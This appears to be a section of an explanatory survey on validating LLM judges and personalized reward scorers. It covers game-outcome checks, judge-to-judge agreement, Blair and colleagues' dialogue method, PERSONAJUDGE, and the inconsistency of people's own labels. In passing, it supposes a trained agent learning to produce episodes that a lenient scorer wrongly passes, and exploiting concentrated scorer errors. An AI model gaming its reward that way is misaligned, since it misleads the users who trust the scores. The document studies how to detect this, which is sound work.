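Collecting human labels takes time, so researchers often test a judge against something quicker to obtain, such as the results of games whose rules decide who did better. In *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), ten language models played 22 games, from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Werewolf. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored each player in every transcript on the seven Sotopia dimensions. Among 15,501 pairs of players who finished the same competitive game with different results, the player with the better result also had the higher overall score 92.5% of the time (tied scores counted as half).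 Averaged over all the games, the judge's scores ranked the ten models in almost the same order as their game results did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

Much of the 92.5% agreement shows only that the judge could read who had won, because the transcript included the result and one of the seven scores was for achieving the goal. Without the goal score, agreement was 81.0%, and knowing the winner may have influenced the remaining scores too. The 0.98 is less relevant to training than it looks, because it comes from averages over hundreds of games, while an agent learns from the label on each episode. A judge can rank ten models perfectly and still get many individual episodes wrong.

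A more basic limit is that the user may want something other than winning. In the bargaining game, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half the tokens. That is poor play under the game's rules, but the new hire might call it exactly right. The judge recorded almost no violations of social rules because deception was part of the games, but a user might consider it a violation when an agent lies on their behalf.

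Researchers can also compare one judge's scores with another's. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained a model to settle moral dilemmas between two characters with conflicting aims. GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward by scoring each solution from 0 to 5 on how far it expanded everyone's ability to act. Afterward, the researchers had GPT-5.2 score 100 of the dialogues with the same instructions. The two models gave the same score to only 28 of them, and weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.17. When GPT-5.2 scored the 100 dialogues again, its scores matched its earlier ones on 91.

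Anantaprayoon and colleagues argue that this is good enough. The training algorithm compares solutions to the same dilemma, so what matters is their order, and GPT-5.2's average did rise with GPT-4o-mini's score:

| GPT-4o-mini's score | Dialogues | GPT-5.2's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 18 | 3.22 |
| 4 | 40 | 3.42 |
| 5 | 40 | 3.58 |

But training uses scores for individual dialogues, and at that level the two judges' scores correlated at only 0.24. GPT-4o-mini gave four fifths of the sample a 4 or a 5, and GPT-5.2's scores for those two groups differed by just 0.16 points on average. Among eight attempts at one dilemma, the two judges would often give different attempts the highest score. No people rated the dialogues, so we can't tell which judge was closer to a human view. A judge can be consistently wrong, so GPT-5.2's consistency doesn't show that it was the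 closer one.

Adding more judges doesn't bring the labels closer to people's judgments if the judges share the same mistakes. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested whether language models could predict people's preferences between two chatbot answers that contained ads, with ties allowed. A majority vote of eight models matched the human label 47.9% of the time in one condition and 50.4% in the other. A single small model with extra training did slightly better in both (50.5% and 55.8%).

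Judges can also disagree about what matters even when they agree about what happened. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 19 language models compared pairs of answers and also judged separate qualities, such as which answer was more specific and which more insightful. Two models agreed on 91.9% of these qualities when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how much weight to give each quality, which is the user's choice.

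This would also explain why agreement is so high when the criteria are already written out. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test of phone assistants that adapt to their users, compared a language model's verdicts on separate criteria with those of human annotators on 100 sampled runs. They agreed 95.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.89, and two different models agreed about as often. But the models and annotators were all given the same criteria. A model that checks criteria this reliably is very useful, but the user still has to confirm that they are the right ones.

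### A test to run before and after training

A user can check a scorer against their own judgment with about 170 hand labels. Before training:

1. Collect 60 transcripts that vary as much as possible. The starting agent may behave too uniformly, so include agents trained for other styles. Aim for at least 20 transcripts that the user would pass and 20 that they would fail.
2. Have the user label them without seeing the scorer's labels, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. Slip ten of the transcripts in a second time near the end. The share of repeats that get the same answer shows roughly how much agreement anyone could expect from the scorer. It also catches a standard that shifts as the user reads, a problem that *PERSONAJUDGE* notes from earlier research.
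3. Give the same transcripts and the scorer's prompt to a second person. If that person and the scorer agree with each other but not with the user, the prompt has left out something the user cares about. If the two people agree and the scorer doesn't, the scorer is misreading the transcripts.
4. Adjust the prompt on half of the transcripts and measure both error rates on the rest. Then fix the wording and the exact version of the model, since an update can change its judgments.

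After training, run the trained agent and the starting agent on the same 50 test cases, shuffle the 100 transcripts, and have the user label them without knowing which agent produced which. The starting agent provides the neutral comparison that the ten-person pilot lacked. Then run the scorer on the same transcripts. The results might look like this:

| | Starting agent | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
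| Yes from the scorer | 24 of 50 (48%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Yes from the user | 22 of 50 (44%) | 31 of 50 (62%) |

The scorer's labels show a 40-point improvement from training, while the user's show 18 points, give or take about 19, so the user can't yet be sure that training helped. The evidence that the scorer is lenient is much stronger. Suppose it passed 15 of the trained agent's episodes that the user failed, and failed two that the user passed. If both kinds of mistake were equally likely, a split that uneven would occur in only about one in 400 tests. Those 15 transcripts are worth reading first because they probably share something that the agent has learned to produce.

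At a minute per transcript, the whole test takes about three hours. That is reasonable for a company that will use the agent many times, but probably not for a new hire with one salary to negotiate. The new hire could instead read 20 random episodes that the scorer approved after training. If all 20 look right, probably fewer than 14% of the approved episodes are bad. If five or more look wrong, the agent isn't ready to negotiate.

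## Learning one person's objective through dialogue

Checking a scorer against a user's judgment assumes that the user already knows what they want and that the scorer can learn it from a short prompt, even though people mean different things by the same word. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, asked 21 people to judge whether an agent in a simple farming game was behaving "respectfully". The board has 36 squares, divided into four orchards with one owner each. The agent earns points for picking apples but none for collecting garbage, and it can walk into its neighbors' orchards.

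The participants' explanations contained 12 different criteria. The most common was whether the agent stayed in its own orchard. Others included whether it took its neighbors' apples, whether it got in their way, how long it stayed on their land, whether it picked up garbage before apples, and whether it wasted time. One participant used a single criterion and three used seven. Only one pair of participants used the same set. Some participants excused trespassing if the other agent had trespassed first.

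All 21 participants then labelled the same 50 episodes. Their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.336. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do, and the kappa for their agreement was 0.460.

### Criteria that appear during labelling

A user may also discover what they mean only by looking at examples. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), people grading the outputs of language models needed criteria in order to grade, but they had to grade some outputs before they could say what their criteria were. Several participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, or reinterpreted the criteria they already had, which the study calls criteria drift.

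Drift doesn't always bring people closer to what they want. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that some of people's concerns became less common once they reviewed concrete outputs, perhaps because the outputs narrowed their attention. One question in the study is how much of the drift is genuine and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs people saw. If the new hire happens to read five negotiations in which Alice gives in, they may conclude that "versatile" mostly means not giving in.

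This is a problem for a prompt that the user writes once, before training. It is also a reason to choose the first examples carefully.

### The dialogue, step by step

Blair and colleagues call their method Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment. It replaces the one-time prompt with a conversation:

1. A program collects more than 1,000 episodes and turns each into a list of numbers, such as the positions of the agents, apples and garbage at every step. It then sorts them into k groups with k-means clustering, which keeps each episode as close as possible to the average of its group. The user sees the most typical episode from each group, so the examples differ from one another.
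2. The user names the value they care about and explains, in one to three sentences per episode, whether the agent showed it.
3. A language model reads these explanations alongside text versions of the episodes. It guesses which criteria the user is applying and lists others to consider. If a user has complained only about trespassing, it might ask whether picking up garbage matters too.
4. The user accepts or rejects each suggestion, giving reasons, and can go back and explain the first episodes again.
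5. The scorer, with the whole conversation in its prompt, labels a separate pool of episodes. The program finds the one that the scorer is least sure about and asks the user to explain it. This repeats until the scorer is reasonably sure about every episode in the pool.

The program measures uncertainty with U from the discussion of graded labels, where U is 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. If the scorer gives "respectful" 0.52 and "disrespectful" 0.44 for one episode, U is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. If it gives them 0.97 and 0.02 for another, U is 0.05. The program would ask about the first episode because its U is higher.

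To save time, Blair and colleagues allowed each participant only one repeat of the early steps and one round of questions about uncertain episodes. Seven of the 21 people in the orchard study chose to explain the first episodes again, as did one of the nine in the driving study. The scorers had four example episodes per person in the orchard study and six in the driving study.

### How well the scorers matched their users

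After the dialogue, participants labelled 50 episodes. Blair and colleagues used 20 of these to test the scorers and the other 30 to train small neural networks for comparison. They also tested a scorer modelled on Kwon and colleagues' method, giving it examples with explanations but no dialogue about criteria. The orchard figures are balanced accuracy, because one answer was much more common than the other, and the driving figures are ordinary accuracy.

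| Source of the labels | Orchard, 21 people | Driving, 9 people |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer with dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Scorer without dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on the person's own 30 labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

The dialogue improved the scorer in both studies. In the orchard study, the gain was 9 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 13. In the driving study, it was 12 points, but the interval ran from 4 to 27 and the result was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Such a lopsided interval suggests that a few of the nine people account for much of the gain.

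The accuracy is less encouraging. With two options, people agree by chance at least half the time, so a kappa of 0.460 means that two participants agreed on average on at least 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.460 = 73% of the dilemmas. A participant's choice was therefore easier to predict from a random other participant's choice than from their own dialogue. In the orchard, if participants said yes about equally often, a kappa of 0.336 means that one person's labels would predict another's with a balanced accuracy of about 67%. The personal scorer reached 68%, about the same as predicting from another participant's labels.

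The 12 criteria show that people's definitions of respect differed. Blair and colleagues take the shared orchard network's 48% as evidence of this, but that figure is weak support. The network had 630 labels, but everyone labelled the same episodes, so it probably had only 30 different ones to learn from. That is hardly enough to learn to interpret an orchard, however many people judged each episode.

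The small networks' task was easier in the driving study. Their input was a list of 26 numbers describing each dilemma, such as the difference in the number of people at risk. Eight of the nine participants cared about minimizing casualties, and eight cared about whether the pedestrians were obeying the traffic rules, so the list already contained much of what mattered to them. When a different kind of network was given pictures of the dilemmas instead, a person's own 30 labels gave only 67%. A caption in the 2024 version says the dialogue method consistently beat the alternatives in this study, but the numbers in the text contradict it.

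The dialogue needs fewer examples, but it doesn't save the user time. Participants spent an average of 16 minutes on it in the orchard study and 18 in the driving study. At the speed they labelled, 30 labels would have taken about eight and seven minutes, respectively. In the driving study, labelling also beat the dialogue by 14 points. The dialogue makes more sense where nobody has good numerical inputs for a network, such as when judging respect in the orchard or courtesy in a negotiation.

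These averages rest on 20 test episodes, the same 20 for everyone in a study. For any one person, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 21 points. Balanced accuracy is even less precise. If someone judged only four of the 20 episodes disrespectful, one extra mistake on those four would lower their score by 12.5 points. The published intervals account for variation in which people took part, but not in which episodes were tested. The participants were students or others recruited at one university, aged 18 to 39.

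Nobody trained an agent on the labels. In the 2024 version, Blair and colleagues argue that this matters little because Kwon and colleagues found that agent accuracy followed label accuracy. That held in the ultimatum game, but not for the negotiation agent trained on GPT-2's labels. If the orchard scorer's mistakes were random, its 68% would correspond to a J of 0.36, and an agent would need roughly eight times as many episodes as with perfect labels. Without the dialogue, J would be 0.18 and the agent would need about 31 times as many. The 9 points gained from the dialogue could therefore greatly reduce the number of training episodes needed, provided the errors aren't concentrated in a behavior that the agent can learn to exploit.

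### Two accounts of the same experiment

The 2024 and 2025 versions of the paper report identical results but describe the experiment differently.

The 2025 version says the system used GPT-3.5. The 2024 version names GPT-4 Turbo for guessing the user's criteria and doesn't name a model for the scorer. Both could be right if the system used two models. The models are several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the studies with a current one. A better model would probably help most in the driving study, where the dilemmas were short written descriptions and the scorer without dialogue did little better than chance.

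The other difference affects what the 9 and 12 points mean. According to the 2024 version, the scorer without dialogue saw only the varied examples from the start of the conversation, with the explanations users gave before anyone had suggested other criteria. According to the 2025 version, it also saw the uncertain episodes chosen later. If the 2024 version is right, the full system also had more examples, which could explain part of the gain. If the 2025 version is right, the gain comes from the conversation about criteria. According to both versions, the two scorers had the same number of examples, which fits the 2025 account better.

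The 2024 version gives the agreement in the orchard study as 0.23 in its discussion but 0.336 in its results section, and the 2025 version also gives 0.336.

### Suggestions that change the answer

In interviews, participants said their idea of respect had changed during the session. Many began with simple rules about boundaries. Some broadened their definition after seeing examples that didn't fit it, and others narrowed theirs. The model's suggestions led at least two participants to consider aspects of respect they hadn't thought of, while one kept their original view after hearing the suggestions.

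Blair and colleagues present this as a benefit, arguing that people construct their preferences in unfamiliar situations and do it better when they reflect. They may well be right. But the participants labelled the test episodes after the dialogue, so the experiment can't show whether the scorer learned the user's views or the user adopted the scorer's criteria. Suppose the model suggests that picking up garbage is respectful, and the user, who had no view about garbage, agrees. The user then labels the episodes accordingly, and the scorer is counted as accurate for predicting a view that it supplied. A scorer given only information from before the suggestions would appear less accurate simply because the user's views had changed.

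People may also choose labels to stay consistent with what they said earlier. One participant in *Who Validates the Validators?* reported giving a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to match their earlier grades. Someone who has just told a chatbot that garbage matters may likewise feel pressure to choose labels that fit that statement.

A better test would have each user label the same 20 episodes before the dialogue, right after it, and a week later. It could also give some users a different list of suggestions. If users' labels followed whichever list they had seen, the objective would be coming from the model. The driving study is slightly reassuring because the dialogue helped there too, even though only one of the nine participants went back to revise their explanations. Stating a reason may help the scorer even when the user's view stays the same.

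### Which episodes to ask about

Asking about the episode with the highest U is simple, but it can waste questions. Suppose the scorer assigns equal probability to two rules, a strict one under which the new hire minds Alice returning to an earlier offer and a lenient one under which they don't. In episode X, Alice returns to an earlier offer, and the chance of a yes is 5% under the strict rule and 95% under the lenient one. In episode Y, Alice does something so ambiguous that the chance is 50% under either rule. The scorer's overall probability of a yes is 0.5 for both episodes, so U is 1 for each. But the answer about X would nearly settle which rule the new hire follows, and the answer about Y wouldn't help at all.

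Information gain distinguishes the two. It is the uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the rule were known:

gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | rule)

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 question and about 0.29 bits for a 95–5 question. The gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits for X and 1 − 1 = 0 for Y.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) used this measure to teach a simulated robot arm how to carry coffee. The program first worked out which aspects of the task its existing demonstrations had left unclear, such as how far to stay from a person. It then chose pairs of movements that differed in those aspects and asked the user which they preferred. Discarding the unreliable information about those aspects improved the robot's performance by 13% after five questions.

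Merker and colleagues also had the program name the aspect of the reward that was still unclear. In a study with 12 people, each answering ten questions per task, each change made the learned reward more accurate, and the two worked best together. People also found the questions easier to answer when they knew what to look at. But some felt constrained, and one wasn't sure how much weight to give the named aspect relative to the others. The simulations showed the same problem when only one aspect was unclear. Repeatedly directing attention to it improved the reward at first but then made it worse, because the answers gave no information about how to weigh that aspect against the others.

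The participants had been told what the robot should do, so the study measures how well people communicate a goal, not whether they discover one. It still suggests that a program could improve the dialogue by showing the new hire two negotiations that differ mainly in whether Alice returns to an old offer, and explaining that this difference is the open question. Later questions should cover the whole negotiation again.

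Selecting episodes by U or information gain will miss mistakes that the scorer makes with confidence. If the scorer wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 and "no" 0.05, U is only 0.1, so the user never sees the episode. Asking the user about a few randomly chosen episodes could reveal such mistakes.

### Other ways to make a scorer personal

Blair and colleagues put the whole conversation in the scorer's prompt, which makes it hard for a user to check what the scorer took from the conversation. Several later systems condense the conversation. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model asks questions until it judges that it has enough information or runs out of messages, and then writes rules. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) turns users' remarks about an assistive robot, such as "it approached too fast",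 into a decision tree. Ten users found making such remarks less work than comparing pairs of robot behaviors.

In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) first watched 12 people try to correct a scorer by chatting with it. One wanted to fix a few scores, but the model rescored everything, and another couldn't put the change into words. To address these problems, they built *Attune*, a tool for scoring documents such as résumés and patient records. It compares documents with one another, derives criteria and rules from the comparisons, and lets the user change a rule or drag a document to the right score. The correction then constrains all later scoring. Eight experts in fields such as law and healthcare tried it and quickly came to trust the criteria, though they may not have questioned them.

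*PERSONAJUDGE*, the largest test of personal scorers covered here, used examples of each person's choices instead of dialogue. Its 32 annotators compared pairs of chatbot answers, choosing one or "neutral", and later explained their choices aloud while watching a replay. Four language models then tried to predict each person's other choices from one to eight examples. The setup the paper recommends, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the person's explanations, correctly predicted choices about which answer was less harmful 58.1% of the time, compared with 48.2% without examples. For helpfulness, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 55.8%. Most of the improvement came from the first four examples.

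The explanations helped more than anything else the researchers collected. Records of where people clicked and how long they spent reading tended to make predictions worse. Predictions were 3 to 4 points better on average when the examples came from the person being predicted rather than from someone else, so the models learned something specific to that person.

The method learned little about each person and couldn't reliably beat a program that always guessed that person's most frequent answer. A personal scorer is most useful when someone disagrees with the majority, which annotators did in roughly one in five cases. In those cases, the method predicted the annotator's answer about 36% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from guessing among three options. A newer model might do better on a yes-or-no task, since the models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and people who often chose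 "neutral" on helpfulness were especially hard to predict.

### People who disagree with their own labels

Some of a scorer's apparent mistakes come from inconsistency in the user's own judgments. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people up to ten times over two weeks which of two patients should get a kidney. In the larger of two studies, with 82 people, participants gave their usual answer about 99% of the time in easy cases but 86% to 88% of the time in controversial ones. Participants had to confirm each choice and went back on fewer than 2% of them, so accidental selections don't explain the inconsistency.

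*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 404 people, found that participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Models trained to predict each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent people than for the most consistent. For the least consistent group, the models usually became less accurate over time, so the inconsistency wasn't only random variation around a fixed view.

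Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or working out what they cared about. Keswani and colleagues point out that a scorer should ignore changes caused by fatigue and follow those that reflect clearer priorities, but that choices alone don't show which is which. This is an argument for asking users for reasons, since a new hire who stops mentioning courtesy after 40 transcripts can at least explain whether it has stopped mattering.

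Researchers rarely measure this kind of consistency. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found it reported in 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing. Blair and colleagues didn't repeat any episodes, and *PERSONAJUDGE* lists the omission as a limitation. When researchers do check, the results depend on how fine the scale is. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rating the similarity of two texts from 1 to 5 gave the same rating on 16 to 19 of 24 repeats and were never more than a point off.

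Repeats also need careful reading, because a scorer can match a user more often than the user matches themselves. If someone gives their usual answer with probability s, two of their labels for the same episode agree with probability

r = s² + (1 − s)²

while a scorer that always gives the usual answer agrees with probability s. At s = 0.86, as in the hardest kidney cases, r is 76% but the scorer could still reach 86%. So a user who contradicts themselves on a quarter of the repeats hasn't made an accuracy of 80% impossible. It also means that inconsistency of this size could account for only part of the gap between the orchard scorer's 68% and a perfect score.

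The user is likely to be least consistent on the episodes that a dialogue asks about. Both kidney studies found that people changed their answers most often when they found the choice difficult, and choosing uncertain episodes tends to select difficult ones. A single answer to a borderline case can influence the scorer's labels for every similar episode, so such a case is worth asking about again later in the session, without showing the first answer. If the two answers differ, the user can write a rule for that kind of case or tell the scorer to leave such cases unlabelled.
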